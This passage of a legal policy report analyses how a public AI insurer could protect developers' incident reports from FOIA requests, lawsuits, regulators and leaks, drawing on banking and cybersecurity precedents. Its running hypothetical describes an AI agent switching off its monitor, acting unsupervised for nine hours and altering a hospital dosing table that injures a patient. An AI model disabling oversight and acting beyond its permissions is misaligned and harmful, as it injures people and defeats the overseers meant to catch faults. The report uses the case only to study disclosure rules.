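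The government's ability to withhold any of these records would depend mainly on Exemption 4. Suppose the developer in the example also reported its March incident to the Under Secretary. The bill requires only a few basic facts, such as the date and the reason the incident qualified, although the Under Secretary could demand more by regulation. A journalist would have a strong case for getting a report limited to those facts, because they reveal so little commercial information. A developer that wanted to protect itself would therefore report only what the rules required, and the government could miss technical detail that makes an incident report useful to an insurer.

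If Congress wants the public to know about serious incidents, the bill should require publication of the basic facts and protect the rest. A clause might read: "Technical details in an incident report are exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code." The bill would also have to define "technical details" and specify when the protection ends. Without an end date, the exemption could keep a repaired flaw secret for decades, because no official would have to show that disclosing it would still cause harm.

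### Public summaries

Other legal systems give the public interest a larger role. Britain's Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and commercial interests only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. It gives firmer protection to information received in confidence and to records that another law keeps secret. The British regulator in the HSBC case is covered by such a law, and told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that publishing the monitor's report would be a crime in Britain. EU institutions must refuse access that would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of inspections and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU's AI Act adds a duty of confidentiality for officials who receive information under it.

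Exemption 4 has no such balancing test, so a mandatory public summary is one way to serve the public interest without asking a judge to weigh it in every case. The HSBC dispute offers some evidence that a summary can be informative. While the monitor's report stayed secret, the Justice Department filed public updates with the court supervising the bank's settlement. In 2015, one update disclosed that senior managers had pushed back against critical findings by internal auditors, which made a final audit report more favourable than it should have been. Another listed the monitor's main recommendations. In January, Judge Contreras held that these updates did not require the government to release the report itself. Eleven years after the 2015 disclosure, the FOIA case had still not made the report public.

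The House of Representatives bill would require developers to publish a "high-level summary" and a redacted copy of each annual audit and each assessment by a verification organization within 30 days of receiving it. From 2028, the Under Secretary would also send Congress and the President an annual report with combined, anonymous information about incidents.

Developers would write the first two kinds of public summary. The bill bans knowingly false statements in the reports that accompany new models, and misrepresentations in the follow-up reports developers send to the Under Secretary, but neither ban mentions these summaries. A developer could describe nine unsupervised hours as "a temporary interruption in monitoring", and the relevant page of the audit might be blacked out. The underwriter or the auditor should write the summary, or at least have to sign it.

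Developers would also probably not stay anonymous in such a small industry. If the annual report recorded one loss of control at one of the largest developers, journalists would need to investigate only a handful of companies. The bill directs the Under Secretary to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or methods of preventing risk, so a cautious official could remove most of what others could learn from an incident.

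A compulsory summary could make developers less candid, especially if it names them. Judge Contreras's ruling suggests that courts take this fear seriously even when they think agencies exaggerate it. But a developer whose policy requires it to report is less free to stay silent than one that reports voluntarily, and it already risks losing a FOIA case over the same facts. A fixed list of the summary's contents would at least let developers know in advance what the public will learn. For the March incident, the list might include the date, the length of time without monitoring, the number of customers affected, whether the developer had fixed the fault and how much the premium had changed.

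## Limiting use by regulators, courts and claimants

A FOIA exemption lets the underwriter refuse a reporter's request, but it does not stop a court, an enforcement agency or Congress from obtaining the same record, or limit how they use it.

Suppose one of the 40 customers in the March incident was a hospital. The unsupervised agent changed a dosing table in the hospital's files, and a patient was badly injured. The developer's lawyers interviewed the engineers and wrote a 30-page report with a timeline, the engineers' explanations and an opinion on whether the developer had been careless. This time the underwriter kept a copy. A year later, three parties want the report: the patient, who is suing the developer; California's attorney general, who is investigating whether the developer misled the public about its safeguards; and a House committee, which has opened an inquiry.

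### Demands that a FOIA exemption does not stop

The patient can ask the developer for its own copy, which FOIA does not cover. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other and subpoena outsiders such as the underwriter. The D.C. Circuit held in *Friedman v. Bache Halsey Stuart Shields* (1984) that a document exempt from FOIA is not automatically privileged in a lawsuit. A federal judge could therefore order the underwriter to produce a trade secret that is exempt from FOIA, probably under a protective order that let only the patient's lawyers and experts see it. State courts generally can't enforce a subpoena against a federal agency, but they can enforce one against the developer.

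Congress can also block discovery by writing a strong enough statute. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the Census Act protected address lists from FOIA requests and discovery.

The attorney general can subpoena the developer under state law and ask the underwriter to cooperate. Agencies may usually share records with one another unless a statute forbids it, but Congress has set conditions on some of this sharing. When bank supervisors give data to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for a merger review, the U.S. Code requires the recipient to keep it confidential. According to PolicyRisk, a legal database, the recipient must also notify the supervisor in writing before passing the data to anyone else, so that the supervisor can object. An AI underwriter's statute could impose the same requirements and also require notice to the developer.

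The House committee has the strongest position. FOIA expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, although the Justice Department treats a request from an individual member as an ordinary FOIA request. The committee can also subpoena the developer. Committees have long maintained that they need not respect attorney-client privilege. The Supreme Court remarked in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep that privilege, but it has never decided the question. If a member read the report aloud in a hearing, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would protect the member from a lawsuit. The underwriter could ask the committee to keep the report confidential but could not force it to.

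### How sharing a report ends its privilege

The developer's best protection against the patient's requests for information is attorney-client privilege, which covers its communications with its lawyers. The work-product doctrine also protects material that the developer or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. Under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the patient's lawyer could ask an engineer what the agent did, but not what she told the developer's lawyers.

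An insurance policy that requires a report after every incident could weaken a developer's claim that the report is protected work product, even before anyone shares it, because the developer would need the report whether or not it expected a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give claimants a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have obtained a similar report even without the threat of a lawsuit.

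If the report is privileged, giving it to the underwriter may end the privilege. Courts disagree about selective waiver, the idea that a company can show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the idea in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the Securities and Exchange Commission its lawyers' report on alleged bribery, and a company that was suing Diversified wanted a copy. The court ruled that the report was still privileged. It reasoned that ending the privilege might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate wrongdoing, according to vLex's *Ninth Circuit Rejects 'Selective Waiver' Of Attorney-Client Privilege In Government Investigations*.

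Every other federal appeals court to consider selective waiver since then has rejected it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) lists nine that had done so before the Ninth Circuit joined them in *In re Pacific Pictures*. In that case, a lawyer represented the heirs of Superman's creators, and the lawyer's employee sent confidential documents to DC Comics. The lawyer gave the documents to federal prosecutors investigating the theft, who promised to keep them confidential. DC Comics then argued that the documents were no longer privileged, and the court agreed despite the prosecutors' promise. According to Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the court rejected selective waiver partly because it did not serve the privilege's social purpose and Congress had shown no wish to create it.

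The documents went to the prosecutors under a subpoena, which the lawyer himself had invited, but this did not preserve the privilege. *Ninth Circuit rejects 'selective waiver' of attorney-client privilege* (Shimada, Bowen and Wang, 2012) explains that a company may still be acting voluntarily when it obeys a subpoena. A contract is even weaker grounds for calling a disclosure involuntary. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave privileged papers to Defense Department auditors and later argued that its defence contracts had left it no choice. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* quotes the First Circuit's answer that the university had made a "voluntary choice" when it became a contractor.

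A developer that hands over a privileged report as a condition of cover is in much the same position as the university. It would have a better argument if the law made cover compulsory, particularly if it objected before complying.

The patient will probably get the report. Her injury claim arises under state law, so even a federal court would mostly apply state privilege law. A California appeals court rejected selective waiver in 2004. *Diversified* would help the developer mainly against claims under federal law in the Eighth Circuit. The developer's other legal files are safer, because under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, giving one privileged document to a federal agency exposes others only if the company waived the privilege intentionally, the documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires a court to consider them together.

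### Two statutes that preserve the privilege

Congress has reversed this result for banks. Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, anyone who submits information to a federal banking agency, a state or foreign bank supervisor or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "in the course of any supervisory or regulatory process" keeps any federal or state privilege against everyone except the recipient. If this rule covered the AI underwriter, the patient could not argue that the developer had lost its privilege by sharing the report, and she would have to prove her case from the logs and the engineers' testimony.

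The rule preserves the privilege only against outsiders, so the agency that receives a document can read it and may be able to use it against the company. The rule also protects only submissions to the bodies it names. Congress passed the rule in 2006 and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but did not add the bureau to the rule until December 2012. In the meantime, banks that gave the bureau privileged documents could not be sure of the same protection. A law creating an AI underwriter should include its own non-waiver rule.

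The underwriter may also need to show the report to another agency. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* describes a companion provision, section 1821(t), which lets certain agencies share privileged material with other federal agencies without waiving the privilege.

A similar rule covers the Federal Insurance Office, the Treasury office that monitors the insurance industry and helps run the terrorism-insurance programme. Under section 313(e) of title 31 of the U.S. Code, giving the office non-public data does not waive or "otherwise affect" any privilege. Unlike the banking statute, section 313(e) makes no exception for the agency itself, so a company could argue that it keeps its privilege even against the office. The office can share data with state insurance regulators under an agreement without ending the privilege. For the terrorism programme,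 a Treasury rule (available on FindLaw) extends this protection to data the Treasury shares with other federal agencies, state regulators "or any other entities".

Section 313(e) would not protect the AI developer in the example. The office's power to demand data covers insurers and their affiliates, and the statute preserves only a privilege to which the data is "otherwise subject". If the developer first gave the report to a private insurer, a court might decide that this waived the privilege, and sending the report to the Treasury would not revive it. A backstop that works through private insurers therefore needs a non-waiver rule that also covers information that developers give those insurers.

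Another weakness of a non-waiver rule is that it protects only material that was already privileged. It would not protect an engineer's frank review of an incident if no lawyer was involved, so developers would have even more reason to run every investigation through their lawyers.

### What limits on use bar and leave open

Some statutes instead restrict how a report may be used, whether or not it is privileged. The table compares five arrangements.

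| Protection | What it bars | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure information (2002) | Release under FOIA or state records laws; direct use in civil lawsuits without consent, if the company submitted it in good faith | Criminal cases; access by Congress and its auditors; evidence obtained another way; public warnings that hide the source |
| Cyber-threat sharing (2015) | Lawsuits over the act of sharing; use of the shared data to regulate a company's lawful activities | Lawsuits over the breach itself; use in writing security rules |
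| Cyber incident reports (2022) | Use of the report or its drafts in any court or regulatory proceeding; regulation based solely on the report | Logs and other existing records; investigation of related crimes; enforcement based on subpoenaed answers |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Use of a report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in an enforcement case | Accidents and crimes; evidence obtained another way |
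| National Transportation Safety Board accident reports | Use of the board's report in a lawsuit for damages | Investigators' factual reports; wreckage; most witness testimony |

**Critical infrastructure information.** A 2002 law, in section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024), protects information that companies volunteer about the security of essential systems such as power grids. Under another part of the Code, a submission is voluntary if the agency did not use its power to compel it. The company must mark the information with a statement that the company expects it to be protected. An official who knowingly discloses the information without authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job.

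An AI developer could not rely on this law for an insurance application. The Congressional Research Service's January 2003 analysis, *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, explains that the law covers submissions to the Department of Homeland Security and excludes information that an agency relies on for licences and permits. Congress could extend the law to a new insurer, but the ban on "direct" use in lawsuits would leave it unclear whether the patient's lawyers could read the report and use it to find other evidence.

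Public-interest groups warned in 2002 that the ban might give companies "unprecedented immunity" from laws on pollution, competition and injury. They also doubted whether a victim of chemical exposure could sue with documents subpoenaed from a company that had already given the same information to the government. The law's exception for independently obtained evidence gives the victim a good argument that they could, but they might have to litigate to establish it. Industry representatives replied that they only wanted to keep volunteered information from being used against them, not to evade existing laws. A Senate bill would have exempted such records from FOIA without restricting their use in lawsuits. Industry called it a workable compromise but preferred the House version, which became law.

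**Cyber-threat sharing.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects technical signs of an attack, called cyber threat indicators, and measures for defending against one. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can sue a private company merely for sharing this information in the approved way. Governments cannot use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, but they may use it to develop security rules for information systems. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the Act exempts the shared information from FOIA and that sharing it does not waive privilege.

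An address that attackers used to steal model weights could qualify as an indicator, but an account of why an agent switched off its monitor probably would not. The patient could still sue over her injury, because the Act protects only the sharing. Federal agencies may use shared indicators only for listed purposes, mainly security and addressing serious threats and certain crimes, so the underwriter probably could not use them to set a premium.

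The Act has also been unreliable. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) records that it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again from late January to early February 2026. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* on 2 November that it would expire again on 11 December. The House defence bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wanted free-speech provisions in return for any long renewal. The Act still protects information that companies shared before it expired, but companies that share during a lapse have no such assurance. An AI developer would struggle to negotiate a yearly policy if the protection for its answers might expire during the year.

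**Cyber incident reports.** A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure offers a better model for AI. Section 681e of title 6 of the U.S. Code keeps the report, and any record a company made for the "sole purpose" of preparing it, out of evidence and discovery. All other records remain available to courts. The section also preserves privilege and cites paragraph (b)(3) of FOIA, which the FRONTIER Act's exemption does not do.

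The words "sole purpose" could leave some of an AI developer's drafts unprotected. If the developer wrote one set of drafts for both the cybersecurity agency and the underwriter, a claimant could argue that the drafts had two purposes and were open to discovery. To prevent this, a statute for the underwriter would have to extend the protection to drafts that a developer prepares for several official bodies.

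**Aviation safety reports.** The FAA's regulations bar it from using a report to NASA's system in an enforcement case, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the FAA. Congress restricted the FAA's release of information from these programmes. Because that restriction binds only the agency, accident victims can still seek the airline's own copies, and courts have disagreed about whether they can get them. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for pilots' reports. In 2008, a judge in Kentucky refused to recognise a privilege for similar reports at Comair after a crash that killed 49 people.

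### A wall between insurer and enforcer

A complete wall would stop the underwriter from giving anything to regulators, prosecutors or claimants. The argument for it is that legal liability can discourage a developer from disclosing information more than a higher premium does. After the March incident, the developer's premium rose by $15 million. If handing over the report also raised its chance of losing a $600 million lawsuit by ten percentage points, disclosure would cost it another $60 million on average. Even if the underwriter offered a generous discount for openness, the developer could still send a cautious two-page letter instead of the report.

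That calculation is hypothetical, and the evidence that legal protection makes companies share more is fairly thin. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's auditors found in April 2001 that infrastructure companies were formally sharing little or no information with the government. Officials partly blamed uncertainty about FOIA. But the auditors also found that government and industry had not agreed on what to share, which a secrecy law would not have fixed.

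The wall could also leave a known danger in place. Suppose the report shows that the monitor the agent switched off also protects patients at 200 other hospitals. The underwriter could require a repair as a condition of cover, but the developer could refuse and drop the policy. If the underwriter then had to keep quiet, the hospitals would go on using a faulty system that a government body knew about.

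Victims could lose evidence in a similar way if a developer sent the underwriter every damaging document it had and then claimed they were all protected.

How much a wall between a public insurer and an enforcer harms the public depends on what the enforcer can find out for itself. The FDIC can use the same examination to set a bank's premium and to order the bank to fix a problem, whereas the Federal Insurance Office has no general power to regulate insurers. A strict wall around an AI underwriter would do less harm if a separate regulator could inspect developers and demand their records. No federal regulator now has that kind of general access to frontier developers. A strict wall would therefore be a mistake if the underwriter's file were the only official evidence of a danger, as it might be.

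An AI regulator could still send its findings freely to the underwriter. Section 313(e) similarly authorises other federal agencies and state insurance regulators to give data to the Federal Insurance Office despite any other law, and existing confidentiality duties continue to apply to the data. This gives a developer little reason to be less candid with the underwriter, since the regulator already has the information.

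### Protecting the report but not the facts

A narrower rule would protect what a developer writes for the underwriter and leave its ordinary records open. The Supreme Court considered such a rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife had died in a crash at an intersection for which Pierce County, Washington, had sought federal safety money. A federal law kept data compiled for such applications out of discovery and evidence, even in state courts. The Court upheld the law but read it narrowly. Under its reading, the law protected data that an office had compiled or collected for the application, but not an accident report that the sheriff had made and kept for police work.

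For the March incident, an illustrative rule along these lines would produce the results below. It assumes that the statute also preserves legal privilege.

| Evidence | Patient | State attorney general | House committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the nine hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers' testimony about what happened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factual report written for the underwriter | Only if she cannot prove the same facts another way | Not as the basis for a penalty | Yes |
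| Lawyers' opinion on carelessness | No | No | Disputed |

The developer should therefore put the facts and its lawyers' opinion in separate documents. The underwriter would receive a factual report covering the timeline and causes, while the developer would keep the opinion. The underwriter might also want the opinion, which helps predict how much a lawsuit will cost, but can usually price the risk without it.

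Even with the logs, the patient would be at a disadvantage. The log of a nine-hour run might be enormous, and she may not be able to afford an expert who can reconstruct what the agent did. The developer could also delete the log. The rule should require developers to preserve the original records for several years after an incident, and let a judge release the factual report if a claimant has no other practical way to prove the facts in it. Federal law already has a similar test for cockpit voice recordings, which a court can order released in discovery only if other available evidence is not enough for a fair trial.

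The rule also needs an exception for disputes between the underwriter and the developer. If Congress copied the 2022 law's ban on using reports in "any trial, hearing, or other proceeding", the underwriter might be unable to prove that a developer had lied on its application. The 2002 law partly avoids this problem because its ban on use in lawsuits applies only to information submitted in good faith. But an honest mistake can also lead to a dispute over back premiums, in which the underwriter would need to show the court what the developer had written.

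Under the 2022 law, regulators generally cannot base enforcement on a company's report alone. But if a company ignores a request for information and then receives a subpoena, the cybersecurity agency may send the company's answers to prosecutors or regulators. A public underwriter with subpoena power could do the same, which would reward developers that answer the initial request. Employees should also stay free to report dangers through whistleblower channels. Otherwise, a developer could keep a fault hidden by telling the underwriter about it.

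### Referral of imminent danger

The 2022 law allows but does not require federal agencies to share and use a report to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. An underwriter should be required to do so, because it could have financial reasons not to. A warning could lead customers to sue the developer, which would increase the claims the underwriter has to pay, and it could reveal that the underwriter had charged too little. It is also concerning that the NRC dropped public safety notices after INPO issued private warnings.

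The statute could require the underwriter to notify a named safety official within 24 hours of finding a specific and imminent risk of death or serious injury. In a referral for the 200 hospitals, the underwriter would identify the monitor and explain how it fails and how to switch it off safely, but would leave out the engineers' interviews and the training method. The official could warn the hospitals or, with the necessary legal power, order the developer to suspend the system, but could not impose a fine based on the referral alone.

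Deciding whether to refer a case would be hardest when the underwriter's experts disagreed about how close the danger was. The underwriter should record its reasons each time it decides not to refer a case, and let an inspector general read those records. Knowing this, a developer might hesitate to mention a borderline fault. Preventing irreversible injuries is worth some loss of candour, since the underwriter can raise a premium the next year if it proves too low.

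## Preventing leaks by staff, contractors and intruders

Limits on how information may be used don't stop people who ignore them. An insider can pass a developer's secrets to a rival or a foreign government, and an intruder can copy them without an insider's help.

The underwriter's own employees would have the widest access. Outside experts would see fewer files, but an expert who tests one developer's model may be working for its competitor a month later. Dozens of reinsurers could take on part of the risk, and they would want to see the evidence used to set the price. A reviewer who left to join a rival would remember a training method even without taking a document. An intruder might reach every insured developer's files through a single poorly secured email account.

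AI secrets already attract thieves. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China's benefit.

### The Trade Secrets Act and its gaps

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information they learned at work, unless the law authorises it. The Act protects a company's processes, operations and financial figures as well as its trade secrets, so it would probably cover a developer's security procedures and training methods. PolicyRisk summarises the penalties as a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and the offender must also lose their job. Under general sentencing law, the fine can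 reach $100,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

Prosecutions are rare. As of August, TRAC, a research service that tracks federal enforcement, listed two for fiscal year 2026 on its page *Disclosure of confidential information generally*.

Contractors are the biggest gap in the Act, which applies to officers and employees of the United States. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* lists only a few other narrow groups, such as people acting for the federal housing-finance regulator and private-sector staff assigned to an agency under an exchange programme. It does not name contractors or reinsurers. The Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, lists the defendant's status as a federal officer or employee among the facts prosecutors must prove. The Act therefore probably would not cover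 an outside laboratory that tested models for the underwriter. The words "being an officer or employee" also leave it unclear whether the Act applies to someone who reveals a secret after leaving the government.

Another federal crime, theft of trade secrets, applies to anyone and carries up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would hurt the owner. A consultant who carelessly described a developer's method at a conference would probably not be guilty.

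The underwriter could close part of the gap by appointing outside experts individually as special government employees, who work for the government part-time or temporarily. The Act would then cover them. This would not work for a whole laboratory or a reinsurer, so Congress would need to extend the criminal penalties to such organisations. It has done something similar for the census, where staff from private organisations who help the Census Bureau must swear to follow its secrecy rules and can go to prison for up to five years if they break them.

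### What contracts and conflict rules must add

A contract can cover carelessness, which criminal law mostly doesn't. It should limit what an expert may use the information for, require the expert to report any loss immediately, and apply the same terms to subcontractors. The developer should be able to enforce the contract directly, because the underwriter might be reluctant to sue an expert it still needs.

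Reinsurers need less information than reviewers. They could usually work from the developer's grade, the main loss scenarios and the underwriter's reasons for the price. But a reinsurer that can't check the evidence may charge more or take a smaller share of the risk, which would leave more of it with taxpayers. A reinsurer that insists on seeing the evidence could read it under the same conditions as the underwriter's reviewers.

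Criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the ban does not cover ordinary contractors. Their contracts should therefore require them to disclose shares in AI companies, paid work for developers and job offers. Reinsurers should disclose large investments in AI developers, because a reinsurer that owned part of one developer could profit from a rival's secrets.

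Lawyers who handle government contracts already know this problem. *Preventing Unfairness When Employees Switch Contractors or Enter Industry From Government*, by McNeish, Walsh and colleagues, discusses unequal access to information and considers remedies such as protesting a contract award. A protest could help a company that lost a contract, but not a developer whose training method had already reached a competitor.

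Existing cooling-off rules do not prevent this kind of leak either. Former federal officials may usually take a job in the industry they oversaw, although they may not lobby the government on particular matters they handled. A stricter law applies to senior bank examiners. For one year after they leave government, they may not work for a bank they examined. The law is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer. But someone who had reviewed one AI developer's secrets could do more damage by joining a competitor, which a similar rule would allow.

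A contract may not be able to keep reviewers from joining a developer's competitor, because California, where several leading developers are based, voids most agreements of that kind. Congress could override that law with a federal cooling-off period that covered competitors too, but this would make reviewers harder to recruit. If a reviewer could earn $1 million a year at a developer and the underwriter paid $250,000 during a one-year wait, the reviewer would lose $750,000. It would make more sense to apply the rule only to the few people who see training methods or unfixed security flaws.

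### How New York Fed documents reached Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal in July 2014, after he had worked for about eight years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. His roles there had included being its main contact with a bank that Goldman advised. American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case* reports that the New York Fed had sent Goldman a notice forbidding Bansal to work on matters involving that bank until early 2015. Goldman assigned him to the team advising the bank anyway.

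Bansal's friend Jason Gross still worked at the New York Fed. On about 20 occasions, Gross emailed confidential documents, about 35 in all, to Bansal's personal address. Bansal forwarded them to his work account and shared some with colleagues. The Federal Reserve (2016) found that Goldman staff had used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win business from clients.

| Who | Consequence |
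|---|---|
| Gross | One year's probation and a ban from banking |
| Bansal | Two years' probation, a $5,000 fine, 300 hours of community service and a permanent ban from banking |
| Goldman, in New York State's case (October 2015) | $50 million and a three-year ban on access to some regulatory information |
| Goldman, in the Federal Reserve's case (August 2016) | $36.3 million, plus orders to monitor email, train staff every year and make the documents inaccessible |
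| Joseph Jiampietro, a Goldman managing director (April 2022) | A permanent ban from banking, which he accepted |

The two insiders pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft in November 2015. Wealth Professional's *Two years’ probation after man’s reputation was “trashed on the internet”* reports that prosecutors had wanted a prison sentence for Bansal, but the judge thought the damage to his reputation was punishment enough. The company that received the documents paid $86.3 million. A payment that large is a better deterrent for AI developers than fining the employee, because a rival could easily reimburse a $5,000 fine.

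Goldman dismissed Bansal and his direct supervisor and reported the matter to the authorities, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist*. Goldman's report suggests that the New York Fed had not noticed 20 emails to a private address. An underwriter could not count on a rival AI developer to come forward as Goldman did, so the underwriter would need to monitor its own outgoing messages.

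The Federal Reserve also alleged that Jiampietro had obtained confidential bank ratings and other supervisory information since 2012, and that he had used Bansal's job interviews to ask about supervisory matters. It first sought to fine him $337,500, but its announcement of the 2022 ban does not mention a fine. If the allegation about the interviews is true, a cooling-off period that began on a reviewer's last day would start too late to cover them. The underwriter should require staff to immediately disclose job talks with a developer, and cut off their access to rivals' files while the talks continue.

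Training would help prevent honest mistakes. Orrick reported that New York's regulator alleged Goldman had not taught its staff what counted as confidential supervisory information or how to protect it. Monitoring email is harder. In Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Saikali Examines Goldman Sachs’ $36M Fine Over Alleged Internal Data Misuse* (2016), the lawyer Al Saikali said it was "virtually impossible" for a firm to meet the Federal Reserve's expectation that it would monitor email for these documents. An automatic scanner can look for a label such as "confidential", but an insider can delete the label before sending the file.

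### The prosecution of John Rogers

Prosecutors accused another Federal Reserve insider, John Rogers, of removing labels in this way. Rogers was a senior adviser in the Federal Reserve Board's international finance division from 2010 to 2021. According to the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced*, he began a secret relationship in 2017 with a Chinese intelligence operative, whom he met in hotel rooms in China under the pretence of teaching classes. The department says he printed restricted documents to take on a trip to China, and removed classification markings from others before emailing them to his personal account.

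In February 2020, investigators from the Federal Reserve's inspector general asked Rogers whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Board, and he answered, "Never." The authorities arrested him in January 2025 and charged him with conspiring to steal trade secrets for China and with making false statements.

Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 a jury in Washington acquitted Rogers of the conspiracy, the more serious charge, but convicted him of making false statements. On 15 July a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison, followed by 12 months of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 60 months.

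Rogers is therefore going to prison for lying about disclosures, after a jury acquitted him of conspiring to steal the information. The underwriter could ask everyone with access to sign a yearly statement of what they had shared and with whom. The federal law against false statements would also cover the contractors that the Trade Secrets Act leaves out, because it is not limited to government staff. Signed statements would not stop a determined spy, but a false one would give prosecutors a charge that is easier to prove.

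### The OCC email breach

In 2025 the OCC, which supervises national banks, discovered that hackers had been reading its email. Fortune (2025) reported that they had access to roughly 150,000 emails, dating back to May 2023, in the accounts of senior supervisors and other staff. Nobody had publicly identified the hackers when the story appeared in April.

The intruder used a service account (one that software normally operates) with administrator powers over the email system. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that Microsoft noticed unusual activity on 11 February and alerted the agency, which confirmed the intrusion the next day and shut the account. In the same letter, the agency promised closer oversight of the contractor that managed the email system.

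The breach was much worse than it first appeared. On 26 February the OCC (2025) announced that a limited number of accounts had been affected and that it saw no sign of impact on the financial sector. On 8 April, eight weeks after Microsoft's warning, the OCC (2025) disclosed that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that some banks learned the extent of the breach from the press. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically and, according to S&P Global, so did Bank of America. Citigroup, which was under a stricter OCC order than its peers, kept sharing. The banks were particularly worried about the security assessments they regularly gave the OCC, which could show hackers where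 to attack next. In mid-April the OCC had still not told them whether the stolen emails contained any of these assessments.

David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the banks' response "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That may be too strong, because OCC examiners working inside the banks kept their access. But if large banks would do this to a regulator that can punish them, AI developers might well do the same to an insurer. The policy should specify what happens after a breach. For example, it could allow the developer to stop sending files but require it to let reviewers read them on its premises within a week. Otherwise, a developer with bad test results could use the breach as an excuse to hide them.

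A good security audit would not have reassured the banks much. In its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), the OCC notes that it achieved Level 4, the second-highest rating, in its inspector general's audit for fiscal year 2025, the year it found the breach. The report also cites an April 2025 check that found no advanced attackers in the OCC's on-premises network, but the intruder had been in the cloud email system.

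### What the bank agencies promised in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, announced a common way of handling the most sensitive examination material. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) gives as examples succession plans, network diagrams, detailed results of simulated attacks and technical details of security weaknesses.

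A bank identifies the material it considers highly sensitive, and examiners decide with its management whether they agree and how to protect the material. Examiners can read it at the bank, view it on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted version or summary. If they later decide they need a copy for their records, they can take one with their superiors' approval. A bank that disagrees can take its concerns to its main federal regulator, but it cannot enforce the statement in court.

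The agencies also promised to warn affected banks of any serious breach of confidential supervisory information, confirmed or possible, within 72 hours. According to the FDIC (2026) press release, the 72 hours run from "discovery". Under the statement itself, the period starts later, once an agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The promise is also subject to "applicable legal considerations", which the agencies do not define, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach to Protect Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) points out.

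This promise might not have helped the banks in 2025. The OCC confirmed the intrusion on 12 February, but two months later it was still working out whether it needed to warn any of them. Under the statement's wording, the 72 hours might not have started by then. Banks must notify their regulator sooner, within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred.

An AI underwriter could do better because it might have fewer than ten frontier developers to warn, while the OCC supervises about 1,000 institutions. It could warn every developer within 24 hours of suspecting a breach, then update each one as it learned what the intruder had read. Some warnings would be false alarms, but a developer could change its passwords and move its most valuable files before the intruder could use the stolen information.

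### What each safeguard costs the underwriter

Keeping less information reduces the damage from a leak but makes it harder to price risk and to defend the price later. The table applies this trade-off to a hypothetical AI underwriter.

| Safeguard | Leak it limits | Cost to underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Review on the developer's premises | Theft from the underwriter's systems | Nobody can later check a conclusion against the evidence without the developer's help |
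| No copying or downloading | Bulk theft by staff or intruders | Reviewers can't easily repeat an analysis or compare developers |
| Need-to-know access | One insider exposing every developer | Reviewers may miss a risk that several developers share |
| Logs of who opened each file | Misuse that nobody notices | A developer that keeps the logs can see what worries the underwriter |
| Short retention | Theft of old files | The underwriter loses evidence of trends and false answers |
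| Destruction | Theft of files nobody needs any more | A mistake is permanent |

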